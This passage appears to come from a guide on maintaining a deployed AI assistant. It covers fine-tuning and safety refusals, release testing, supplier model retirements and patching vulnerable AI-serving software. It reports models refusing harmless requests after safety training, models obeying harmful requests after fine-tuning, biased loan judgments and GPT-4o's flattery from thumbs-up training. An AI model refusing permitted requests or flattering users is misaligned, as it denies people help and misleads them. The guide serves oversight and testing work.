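Adding safety examples does more. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 of them into each set of 5,000 task examples. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with a refusal and 150 were harmless requests with a helpful answer. They used the examples in two ways. Supervised replay trains the model to write the supplied answers. Distillation instead trains it to keep its scores for possible next tokens close to those of the original model. The table averages three task orders:

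| Training | Mistral: harmful requests obeyed | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests obeyed | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

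Supervised replay made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests in this test, a problem that its scores on the three tasks did not reflect. The requests are meant to sound alarming, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals, but a tenant who asks how to kill rats in the loft still needs an answer. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and both kinds of training, Mistral's refusal rate was 11 to 15 points lower on harmless requests, and its compliance rate was 1 to 6 points higher on harmful ones.

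Distillation suits an operator that was satisfied with the original model's behaviour, because it mostly preserves that behaviour, including its faults. After distillation, Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

The order of training also mattered. When trained on the three tasks alone, Llama ended up obeying between 19.6% and 52.1% of harmful requests, depending on the order of the tasks. The figure rose to only 10.4% after a first round of training on science questions, but the orders that put those questions last ended at 47.7% on average. A safety test after the first round is therefore a poor guide to how safe the model will be after the third.

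#### Repairing a model after training

If fine-tuning has made a model less safe, the operator can try to repair it afterwards. Task arithmetic subtracts a model's weights from those of the same model after extra safety training, then adds the difference to the damaged model. This takes seconds, whereas repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint takes hours. Seth and colleagues also tried unlearning, which trains the fine-tuned model not to give harmful answers.

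| Model and training topic | Original | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

These percentages measure only refusals of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Several repaired models refuse more than the original did, and some of the increase may be excess caution. The comparison also comes from the makers of the repair software.

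Trying to restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning can do more damage than the fine-tuning itself. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 medical consultations, and its refusal rate on one test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Repairing it with task arithmetic at full strength cut the rate to 13.5% and lowered the model's score on medical exam questions to 20.7%, worse than guessing among four options. SafeMerge, a gentler method that adjusted only some layers, brought the refusal rate back up to 72.0% and left the exam score near its original level.

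Their loan example shows why an operator needs tests from its own field. After a credit model was trained on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on a general safety test fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but the share of its answers that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repair and further adjustment raised the refusal rate to 97.5%, above the original, but 83.3% of answers were still biased. The bias percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 prompts, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain. A housing association that trained a model on its past letting decisions should still check for the same bias.

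Published safety results for a ready-made specialist model are no substitute for testing it. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that Aloe-Beta, a medical model whose training included safety examples, gave unsafe responses 23.9% of the time, against 59.7% for the model it came from. That starting model had no instruction training, which exaggerates the improvement. UltraMedical, trained without safety examples, got worse by 59.6 points. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models from the same two families on instructions for a care robot, and found that UltraMedical had improved and Aloe had deteriorated. Small samples also make some results uncertain. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B made biased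 judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases, against 6 of 40 for the original, a difference that chance could explain.

### Training on past answers and user feedback

The association's question log is a convenient source of training data, but it includes the assistant's mistakes. Suppose staff train a new version on every answer from January to September. At 50 notice questions a week, about 650 of the 1,950 answers on that subject date from before the April change and give the old rule. Training would push the model to reproduce those answers as well as the correct ones. If staff then train the next version on this version's answers, any remaining errors will be in the training data again.

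When Fraser and colleagues trained their Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, it lost much less safety than when they trained it on the human-written answers. They conclude that new content or a new format causes most of the loss. But the experiment did not test accuracy, and a model that only repeats its own answers gains no new facts. Staff should check any logged answer against the current rule before training on it.

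Selecting answers for retraining by user feedback can increase the share of wrong ones. For example, a system might give tenants 900 correct answers saying they cannot have something and 100 wrong answers saying they can. If 1% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones get a thumbs-up, the approved set contains 9 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. OpenAI took the same risk on a far larger scale when it used thumbs-up ratings, which it believes contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. Feedback also comes only from users who choose to give it, so topics that matter to other users may hardly appear in the approved set.

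### Deciding whether to release an update

Suppose the association runs the old and new versions of its assistant on the same 1,000 test cases. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 |
| Old version wrong | 65 | 35 |

McNemar's test, like the coin-toss test for confirming a fall in quality, uses only the cases whose result changed. With b new failures and c new successes, its statistic is:

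(b − c)² / (b + c) = (45 − 65)² / (45 + 65) = 400 / 110 ≈ 3.64

If the two versions were equally good, a statistic at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06), so the result misses the usual 5% standard, which requires a statistic of at least 3.84. The data are compatible with anything from no improvement to a gain of about four percentage points.

The new version is therefore probably better on average, but the test counts a missing web link and a missed gas leak as one failure each. Somebody has to read the 45 new failures. The reader might find this:

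| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The answer is right, but the automated grader rejected its wording | 14 |
| The answer is correct but leaves out a useful link or phone number | 19 |
| The answer gives the old notice period | 9 |
| The tenant reports a smell of gas and gets a repair appointment, with no emergency number | 3 |

The first group are grading mistakes, not failures. Staff should check the 65 new successes for grading mistakes too, or all their corrections will favour the new version. The nine notice cases probably share one cause, such as a search that returns an old document.

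The three gas cases should stop the release, and would be reason enough to stop it even if the p-value were 0.001. If the test cases reflect what tenants ask, three in 1,000 means about 15 such answers a week, and no number of better answers about bin collection makes up for them. After a fix, staff should rerun all 1,000 cases and add new gas questions, since the fix may work only for the three they found. Reading all 110 changed cases takes under four hours at two minutes each.

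As another quick check, Abbas and colleagues propose recording what kind of response each version chose, such as answering, declining or passing the question to a person. This would catch a gas question that used to go to a person and now gets an ordinary answer, but it would miss the nine notice cases because both versions answered them.

### A gate that every update must pass

Chishti and colleagues turn this kind of judgment into rules that an operator sets before an update arrives. Their framework, from April 2026, has three components:

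- Production contracts state what the system must do, with thresholds that staff can measure. The association's might require the emergency number in every answer about gas.
- A risk-category-based regression suite groups test cases by what could go wrong and scores each group separately, so that a gain on easy questions cannot hide a loss on dangerous ones.
- Compatibility gates compare each group's score with its contract. If any group falls short, the update waits for a review.

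One suggested release gate for an assistant that writes software requires a pass rate above 95% on database code, perfect formatting of structured data and no security violations. The new version in the release example would pass a gate that required only 90% overall, but fail one that allowed no failures on gas questions.

The framework has had very little testing beyond the small manual trial of Claude models described earlier, which ran 25 prompts three to five times each on seven models. Functions for logging in and querying databases stayed stable across the models, while tasks that required strictly formatted data often broke. Scoring the categories separately therefore revealed a difference that one overall score might have hidden. But the trial did not use a gate on a working product, so it cannot show whether gates prevent harm or how often they would block a good update. Chishti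 and colleagues also say they chose their thresholds by intuition, and that nobody yet knows how to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough of a system's behaviour.

### What a maintenance budget must cover

Badagi and colleagues list the costs of checking an AI system as calls to the grading model, human review, upkeep of the test cases and computing, and they add that the work needs skilled staff. They give no figures. For the association, a rough estimate might look like this:

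| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | 400 new or corrected test cases, 10 minutes each | 67 hours |
| Automated grader | 4,600 answers a week, including the anchors | About $370 |
| Human review | 1,200 live answers a quarter, 2 minutes each | 160 hours |
| Release testing | Six updates, with 110 changed cases to read for each | 22 hours |
| Named staff | Half a day a week for notices, index rebuilds and investigations | 208 hours |

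That comes to about 457 hours, or more than a quarter of a full-time job. The grader, the item most likely to appear on a supplier's invoice, costs less than one hour of staff time a week.

Fine-tuning would add a great deal of work. Preparing 5,000 checked training examples, the number Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used for each task, would take about 417 hours at five minutes each. Writing safety examples and testing the result would take more time. The association would have to repeat part of this work each time a rule in the training set changed.

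To judge whether an update is worth its cost, the association can look beyond the price of running the model. Abbas and colleagues add up the expected cost of each request:

cost = c + q₁r + q₂h + Σ pₖLₖ

Here c is the price of the first answer; q₁ is the probability of a retry and r its price; q₂ is the probability that a person must step in and h the price of that person's time. The last term multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does. Suppose the association handles 5,000 questions a week at one cent per answer and refers 5% of them to staff at $4 each. It then spends $50 a week on answers and $1,000 on referrals, so an update that safely cuts referrals to 4% saves $200 a week. Abbas and colleagues leave severe harms out of the sum and limit their probability separately, so that savings elsewhere cannot offset a missed gas leak.

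## Replacing a model that its supplier withdraws

The association can decide when to rebuild its index or fine-tune a model, but its supplier decides when to retire the model, meaning to stop serving it. Because the association never held the weights, it cannot run the model itself after that date and needs a tested replacement in place beforehand.

### From notice to shutdown

OpenAI describes each of its models as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still answers requests, but it has a shutdown date and usually a recommended replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earlier stage, "legacy", for models that get no more updates and may be deprecated later. In *Model lifecycle*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses "legacy" for models on Bedrock, its model-hosting service, whose retirement is already scheduled.

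Requests to a retired model normally fail. Anthropic returns a 404 error, the code that browsers show for a missing web page. Tenants would get no answer from the association's assistant, and staff would probably hear about it within the hour.

Some suppliers redirect the request to another model instead. Google announced the deprecation of gemini-3.7-flash and its redirect to gemini-3.8-flash in a single changelog entry, eight weeks after releasing the older model. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists a similar case at Microsoft, which scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before their retirement. A redirect prevents an outage, but tenants then get advice from a model the association has never tested, and staff may not find out for months.

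### How much notice suppliers give

On 29 October 2026, Facchini compared the notice that suppliers state in their documentation with the notice they gave for the models in the bias study:

| Supplier or host | Stated minimum for stable models | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Google | None | 3½ months for gemini-2.0-flash |
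| Anthropic | 60 days | No model in the study had retired |
| Together AI, a host | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had stated. OpenAI allows itself a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given for the shorter notice on gpt-4.1.

Two cases are too few to show how often suppliers fall short of their stated notice periods. OpenAI gave the same three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, but gave the full six months for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1. Anthropic has kept to its 60-day minimum. It has given 60 to 62 days' notice since December 2025, compared with more than six months for Claude 3 Opus in 2025.

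Notices issued since Facchini's review have met the stated minimums. On 10 November, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would withdraw its image model gpt-image-2, the minimum for that kind of model. On 23 November, Anthropic gave exactly 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, which it will retire on 22 January 2027.

Suppliers can change these minimums at any time, because they appear in documentation rather than contracts. Facchini found that every supplier's standard terms let it change or end the service, and that none guarantees a fixed model. Google's terms allow it to discontinue any API without liability. OpenAI's terms let customers leave if the company materially reduces the service, but this is little help to an operator that wants to keep using it. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

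Suppliers can change a retirement date after announcing it. In April 2026, Google Cloud changed the retirement dates of three Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October. Notices can also contain mistakes. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an OpenAI email about retirements in 2026, includes a correction that one of the models is not being retired. The person responsible for the assistant should check each email against the supplier's current list.

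### Why suppliers retire models

Keeping a model available takes up computing capacity that the supplier could use for another model. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring models, and acknowledges that users have to migrate and researchers can no longer repeat their studies. In its email in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI cites better reliability and a simpler choice of models.

Low use also makes it harder to justify keeping an old model. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, although some were strongly attached to it. Each extra model needs support, evaluation and safety monitoring. These are reasonable grounds for retiring a model, but they depend on the supplier's costs. An operator whose assistant works well still has to pay for a migration it did not want.

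### Why an audit of the old model does not cover the new one

A replacement may share its predecessor's bias but show it to a different degree or in different decisions. Facchini's second study tested four older models and their successors on the investment task. The table shows how much more money founders from prestigious universities received on average, with Cohen's d in brackets. Refusals to invest are counted as zero.

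| Supplier | Older model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1: €12,966 (0.37) | gpt-5.6-sol: €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash: €32,141 (0.42) | gemini-3.7-flash: €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: €31,421 (0.24) | V4-Pro: €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411: €24,084 (0.23) | mistral-large-2512: €19,691 (0.51) |

All eight models favoured these founders. In a later test of six models on six business pitches, the advantage was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, so the result doesn't depend on one pitch.

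How much the bias changed depends on the measure. By Cohen's d, Mistral's successor looks more than twice as biased as the model it replaced, but its gap in euros is smaller. Its amounts varied much less from one request to the next, so the smaller gap was larger relative to the spread.

With DeepSeek's successor, most of the bias shifted from how much money founders received to whether they received any. Among funded founders, the advantage of a prestigious university fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in how often the model invested at all rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who repeated only the first measurement would have reported a large improvement.

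The evidence that successors differ from the models they replace is stronger for the overall pattern than for any single effect. A joint test of nine effects, including gender and origin, showed a difference in all four pairs. For the university effect alone, only DeepSeek's change remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Facchini also measured the two models in three of the pairs a year apart, so changes in how the suppliers ran the models could have contributed to the differences. Single measurements are also rough. The effect size (d) for gpt-5.6-sol was 0.34 in September 2026 and 0.17 five weeks later.

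An old audit is still useful for deciding what to test. If the association once checked whether its assistant treats repair requests differently according to the tenant's name, it should repeat the check on any replacement, measuring both whether the assistant offers an appointment and how soon. Facchini recommends treating a deprecation notice or a redirect as a trigger for a new audit. For example, when gemini-3.7-flash was redirected to gemini-3.8-flash, a customer who kept using the old name would have moved to the new model without doing anything. In separate runs five weeks apart, the university effect was 0.41 for the old model and 0.61 for the new one.

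### A migration in three months

The example record kept by the association lists gpt-5-2025-08-07, for which OpenAI gave six months' notice. Suppose instead that it used gpt-4.1 and learned on 14 October 2026 that the model would shut down on 14 January. A workable plan for those 13 weeks is:

| Weeks | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14–20 October | Name the person in charge and find every program that uses the model |
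| 2–3 | 21 October–3 November | Run the regression and emergency questions on three candidates |
| 4–5 | 4–17 November | Adapt the prompt and settings for the best two, then test again |
| 6–7 | 18 November–1 December | Run the old and new models side by side on live questions |
| 8–9 | 2–15 December | Switch 5% of tenants for two days, half for ten days, and everyone from 14 December |
| 10–13 | 16 December–12 January | Keep the old model as a fallback, then make the second candidate the fallback |

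**Finding every dependency.** Searching the assistant's own code will miss programs that other people built. Make, for example, lets customers link programs together without writing code. Its notice *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned that any workflow still using either of two retiring Claude models would fail. The association might have such a workflow sorting incoming email. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and access key, which can reveal forgotten programs. But a tool that drafts rent letters once a year won't appear in last month's usage, so staff should also ask colleagues.

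If the automated grader also uses the retiring model, staff should replace the grader before the assistant and check the new grader against the anchors. Changing both at once would make it hard to tell which change had affected the scores.

Fine-tuned models take the most time to replace. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model. It will also stop letting its remaining fine-tuning customers start new training jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before gpt-4.1 shuts down. An operator with a fine-tuned gpt-4.1 therefore has less than three months to train a replacement at OpenAI, and may need to move to another supplier.

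**Choosing candidates.** The supplier's recommendation is a sensible first candidate, but it can change during the notice period. The company Make told its customers to replace Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic now recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5. Staff should also check how long each candidate is likely to last. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, it recommended Claude Haiku 4.5 as the replacement, but guaranteed that model's availability only until 15 October 2026. That date has passed, so an operator that followed the recommendation could get another 60-day notice at any time.

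**Adapting the prompt and settings.** The association's old temperature setting of 0.2 may have no effect on a new model, or may cause an error. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature. Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, which returns an error if a program sends it. An ignored setting is harder to find in testing than an error, and the answers may vary more than staff expect.

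DigitalOcean, a hosting company, advises customers to review their system prompts because the newer model follows instructions more precisely. For example, an instruction to keep answers short might have been harmless with the old model but could cause the new one to leave out the emergency number for a gas leak.

**Running both models side by side.** The program sends each live question to both models but shows the tenant only the old model's answer. Over two weeks this gives about 10,000 pairs of answers, and the automated grader can flag the pairs that differ so that staff can read them. At one cent an answer, the second model adds about $50 a week. As in a replay, the new model must use a test copy of the repairs calendar. The tenant's next question responds to the old model's answer, so this method doesn't test long conversations well, but the staged switch does.

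#### Where the timetable slips

The plan leaves a month between the full switch and the shutdown. But suppose the notice goes to a contractor who has left, and staff find it three weeks late. The staged switch then runs from 23 December to 3 January, when the office is closed and tenants are asking about broken boilers. Everyone moves to the new model on 4 January, ten days before the old one is shut down. If the new model also fails the gas questions and staff need two weeks to correct and retest the prompt, the full switch slips to 18 January, four days after the shutdown.

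A supplier may also withdraw its testing tools during the migration. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for Evals, which customers use to run regression tests, and for its service for storing reusable prompts. That date falls in week 7 of this plan. An association that used both services would have to move its tests and prompts elsewhere while replacing its model.

The plan moves the last tenants 61 days after the notice, so it would not work with the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives, because the old model would already be gone. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives 14 days, which is barely enough time to find the dependencies and start testing candidates. An operator with that little notice has to do some of the work in advance, for example by running its regression set on one alternative model every quarter.

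If the association is still running late, it should shorten the side-by-side run before it cuts any emergency testing. It can also send gas, fire and flooding questions to staff until the new model passes.

### Different dates at different hosts

A model's retirement date can depend on who serves it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Bedrock kept it until 10 September in its main regions, including London. It remained available until 13 November in five other regions and until 27 November in central Canada.

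Customers in those six regions could use Claude 3 Haiku for longer but got short notice of its withdrawal. AWS states that a model spends at least six months in the legacy stage, but it moved the model to that stage in these regions only in October, between 31 and 43 days before its end of life. Customers who had seen AWS's March notice for the main regions would have had reason to expect the withdrawal.

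A supplier can also retire the same model on different dates in different products. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives business customers until 3 April 2026 to use GPT-4o in the custom chatbots they had built, although OpenAI removed the model from ordinary ChatGPT on 13 February. GPT-4o will remain available through OpenAI's API until January 2027. Staff who read about a retirement in the news need to check which services it covers.

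An operator that acts quickly can sometimes keep a withdrawn model for longer by moving to another host. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November 2026, but AWS will keep it on its Bedrock service until 8 April 2027. AWS does not let new customers adopt a model once it enters the legacy stage, and Sonnet 4.5 entered it on 8 October. An operator that heard of the retirement from Anthropic on 30 September therefore had eight days to start using the model on Bedrock. AWS also warns of higher prices for the last three months, and customers may lose access to a legacy model if they don't use it for 15 days. An operator that keeps one as a fallback should therefore send it a few test questions every week.

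### Losing a model without notice

Notice periods apply to planned retirements, but a model can also become unavailable temporarily. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, when it returned with a new safety filter. Facchini gives these dates but no cause.

If the association had used Fable 5 with no alternative, staff would have had to handle about 13,600 questions in those 19 days. When the model returned, they would have needed to retest it before reconnecting it, because a new filter can block questions that the model used to answer. A fallback has to be ready beforehand, with its own tested prompt and a working account.

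### Which remedies help

**A second supplier** is a small operator's best protection against both sudden loss and short notice. It must run a different model, because a second host for the same model would not help if the maker withdrew it everywhere. Some hosts are also bound to the maker's schedule. On Bedrock, for example, AWS applies OpenAI's retirement terms to GPT-6.1 Sol. The association would have to maintain a second prompt, agree terms for handling tenants' data and run its regression questions on the second model every quarter, because an untested account would be a weak fallback.

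**Open weights** give more protection, because nobody can retire a copy that the operator has downloaded. An operator that relies on a host can still lose access, but it may find the same weights elsewhere. Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-request service in May 2026, while AWS plans to serve the same model until 30 March 2027. Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts rarely state the numerical precision they use, so the association would still have to test the new host's copy. The association could avoid depending on a host by running the model itself, but this would give its two IT staff more work.

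**Extended access** may suit a large customer. OpenAI says some developers may be able to reserve dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team. A housing association with 5,000 questions a week should not count on getting this or being able to afford it.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, according to Facchini, but preserving a model's weights does not keep a service that uses it running. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, though it has not promised to do so or given a date. If it releases them, researchers could repeat an old bias test on the original model. Until then, if a tenant complains about advice from a retired Claude model, the association has to investigate using its own records, because staff can no longer rerun the question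 on that model.

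## Patching the software around the model

An operator that downloads open weights no longer depends on a supplier's retirement dates, but it must patch known security flaws in the software that runs the model. An operator that calls a supplier's model has less software to patch. The housing association still runs its own search tool, its booking connector and the library that sends requests to the API, and a flaw in any of them could let a stranger read tenants' conversations.

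Most of these flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, which a patch (a corrected version of the program) removes. Prompt injection remains after patching because it works on the model itself.

### From discovery to attack

Langflow is a free tool for building AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by calling other software. In early 2025, the security company Horizon3 found that a stranger could take over a Langflow server without logging in. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, gives the dates up to 9 April, and GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, gives the last two:

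| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Horizon3 reports the flaw privately to Langflow |
| 5 March | Langflow's developers add a fix to its code |
| 31 March | Langflow releases version 1.3.0, which contains the fix |
| 7 April | The flaw appears in the public catalogue as CVE-2025-3248 |
| 9 April | Somebody outside Horizon3 publishes a working attack |
| 5 May | The US government lists the flaw as one that attackers are using |
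| 26 May | US federal agencies must have fixed it or stopped using Langflow |

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Its number lets operators, suppliers and scanning programs refer to the same flaw. Horizon3 asked MITRE, which runs the catalogue, for a number on 10 March. It was still waiting on 2 April, when it asked the security company VulnCheck for one. VulnCheck assigned a number the next day.

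Langflow's code is public, so from 5 March attackers could have worked out the vulnerability by reading the fix. Users waited another 26 days for a release that contained the fix, and many then did not install it. Censys' *May 7 Advisory* (2025) counted 1,156 Langflow servers reachable from the internet. Of these, 360 reported a vulnerable version, 287 reported the fixed one and 509 reported none. More than half of the servers that reported a version lacked a fix that had been available for 37 days.

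### What a severity score and a KEV listing tell an operator

The Langflow flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage it would do. The score was high because the attack worked over the internet, needed no account and did not depend on a user's mistake. The score does not measure whether anyone is using the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) shows that the record listed the 9.8 score from the first day, when its exploitation field still read "none".

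Operators can check the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists flaws once it has evidence of attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* reports that the additions of 26 August 2026 included a flaw with a severity score of 5.1 and another for which Microsoft had offered a patch for seven years. An operator that patched only flaws scored 9 or above would have left both open.

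KEV is also much shorter than the full catalogue. In Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), Ryan Dewhurst of the security company KEVIntel puts the average at about 200 new CVEs a day, or about 600 in three days. CISA added 15 flaws to KEV in the three days from 23 to 25 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026).

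A flaw's absence from KEV is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. CISA listed the Langflow flaw four weeks after its CVE appeared. Dewhurst says the list is incomplete and favours what US agencies use, but his company tracks exploited flaws that CISA has not yet listed, so it has an interest in that claim. A listing also doesn't prove that attacks succeed. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* describes two flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, which CISA listed on 26 October 2026. Three days earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had seen only probing and failed attempts.

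In June 2026, CISA replaced its older patching rules for federal agencies with a directive called BOD 26-04. It sets deadlines by four questions:

1. Can anyone on the internet reach the affected system?
2. Is the flaw in KEV?
3. Can an attacker automate the attack?
4. Would a successful attack give full control of the system?

If every answer is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. According to CyberScoop, it must also check whether somebody has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. Agencies have two weeks or two months to fix lower-risk flaws, according to Paubox. Automox says the old rules gave them roughly two weeks for everything in KEV.

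The directive does not bind a housing association, but the questions are free to use and take a few minutes to answer. The association may also benefit through its suppliers, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, requires those services to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

### Where the flaws arise

The table gives one case for each of four parts of an AI system. The Langflow count comes from Censys. The others come from Xu, Li and colleagues' year-long scan in *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) and Oligo Security. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer.

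| Part | What an attacker could do | Systems found | Age of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software: Ollama, CVE-2024-37032 | Run programs on the server | About 1,400 public servers reporting a version without the fix, February 2026 | More than a year |
| Agent-building tool: Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Run programs on the server | 360 public servers reporting a version without the fix, May 2025 | 37 days |
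| Model file format: Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Read users' conversations and access keys from the server's memory | About 300,000 public servers, of any version, May 2026 | 69 days |
| Copied code: servers made by Meta, vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular | Run programs on the server | Thousands of public connections, only some clearly to AI servers | Meta's fix was seven months old when vLLM fixed its own copy |

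Anyone who could send requests to an Ollama server could exploit the third flaw by sending the server a malformed model file. The fix came out on 25 February 2026 in version 0.17.1, but Borecraft reports that the release notes did not call it a security fix. The flaw did not get a CVE number until 28 April. Before then, according to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, scanners and patching tools had no entry to match. An operator that installed only announced security fixes would have stayed exposed for two months longer than one that installed every routine release as it came out.

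When no patch is available, operators have to find a way to do without the faulty component. In April 2026, for example, researchers at Striga and CERT Polska disclosed two flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows that could let an attacker's program run at every login. According to Borecraft, Ollama had not announced a fix as of version 0.23.2.

**Copied code.** In the fourth case, researchers at Oligo found in 2024 that Meta's Llama Stack unpacked data from strangers in a way that could run programs hidden in it. They then found nearly identical code in other projects. One file in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Meta fixed its version in October 2024, vLLM and NVIDIA in May 2025, and Modular in June. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve had none.

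Each of those fixes also showed attackers what to look for in the remaining copies. Some copies have no CVE number, so an operator who searches the CVE catalogue for its product's name finds nothing. Oligo warns that intruders could steal data or use the servers to mine cryptocurrency, as in the earlier ShadowRay attacks.

**Agent-building tools** carry a further risk because they are built to run code. Sunkavally notes that Langflow lets any logged-in user run programs on the server by design, and that the 2025 patch only made the faulty entry point require a login. Attackers have since exploited at least two more Langflow flaws. CISA added the latest to KEV in August 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). That flaw affects versions up to 1.10.0, so servers with the 2025 fix needed a further update.

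**Connectors** to other tools increase the damage that any of these flaws can do. The association's booking connector holds a password for the repairs contractor's calendar, so an intruder who takes over that machine can use the calendar too. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of public Ollama servers, found that 48% advertised the ability to call tools. This figure indicates possible damage. It doesn't show how many servers had flawed connectors, or any tools connected at all, since a model can have the ability without anyone using it.

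### Exposed servers and vulnerable servers

Reports of a new flaw often count every server exposed to the internet, whatever version it runs. The Hacker News reported in *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) that the model-file flaw likely affects over 300,000 servers, but Cyera's estimate of 300,000 is for Ollama servers exposed to the internet, some of which must already have had the fix.

Xu and colleagues measured both by contacting every public IPv4 address (the older and more common type) once a day from 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026. They tried the port, or numbered channel, that Ollama normally uses. If an Ollama server answered, they asked which models it held and, from the second week, which version it ran. They sent no prompts and changed nothing.

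The number of exposed servers depends heavily on how a survey counts:

| Survey | Period | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One year | 152,137 addresses in all, 16,059 on the last day |
| SentinelLABS, with Censys | 293 days | 175,108 in all, with a persistent core of 23,000 |

A total for the year counts a server more than once if its address changes, as cloud addresses often do. In the scan by Xu and colleagues, 26.4% of addresses appeared on only one day. *Ollama Drama*, a one-off count by Censys in September 2025, found 10,600 servers, of which 1,500 replied to a test question. Over a quarter of the servers Censys found were not on the usual port, so the year-long scan would have missed them.

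By the end of the year-long scan, 41% of the servers that reported a version (roughly 6,000) were running one older than 0.12.4, which fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass login checks. About 9% were running a version older than 0.1.34, which fixed the first flaw in the table of cases. These servers are probably vulnerable, but a version number does not prove that an attack would work. The operator's settings may block the attack, and some servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

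For each of five flaws, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses of these servers that lacked the fix at the start. By the end, only 0.43% to 2.90% were running a fixed version, and between 30% and 65% had disappeared. The share of old versions fell for some flaws, mainly because new servers arrived with newer software. The true rate of patching may be somewhat higher, because when an operator replaces an old server with a new one at another address, the study counts a departure and an arrival rather than an update.

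Operators may not know that their server is public. Cyera says that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, but SentinelLABS says that an ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same machine. Xu and colleagues agree with SentinelLABS, but add that the official ready-made package, run with its standard instructions, accepts requests from anywhere. The association can check its own server by trying to reach it from a phone that isn't on the office network.

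### Why a patch can change the answers

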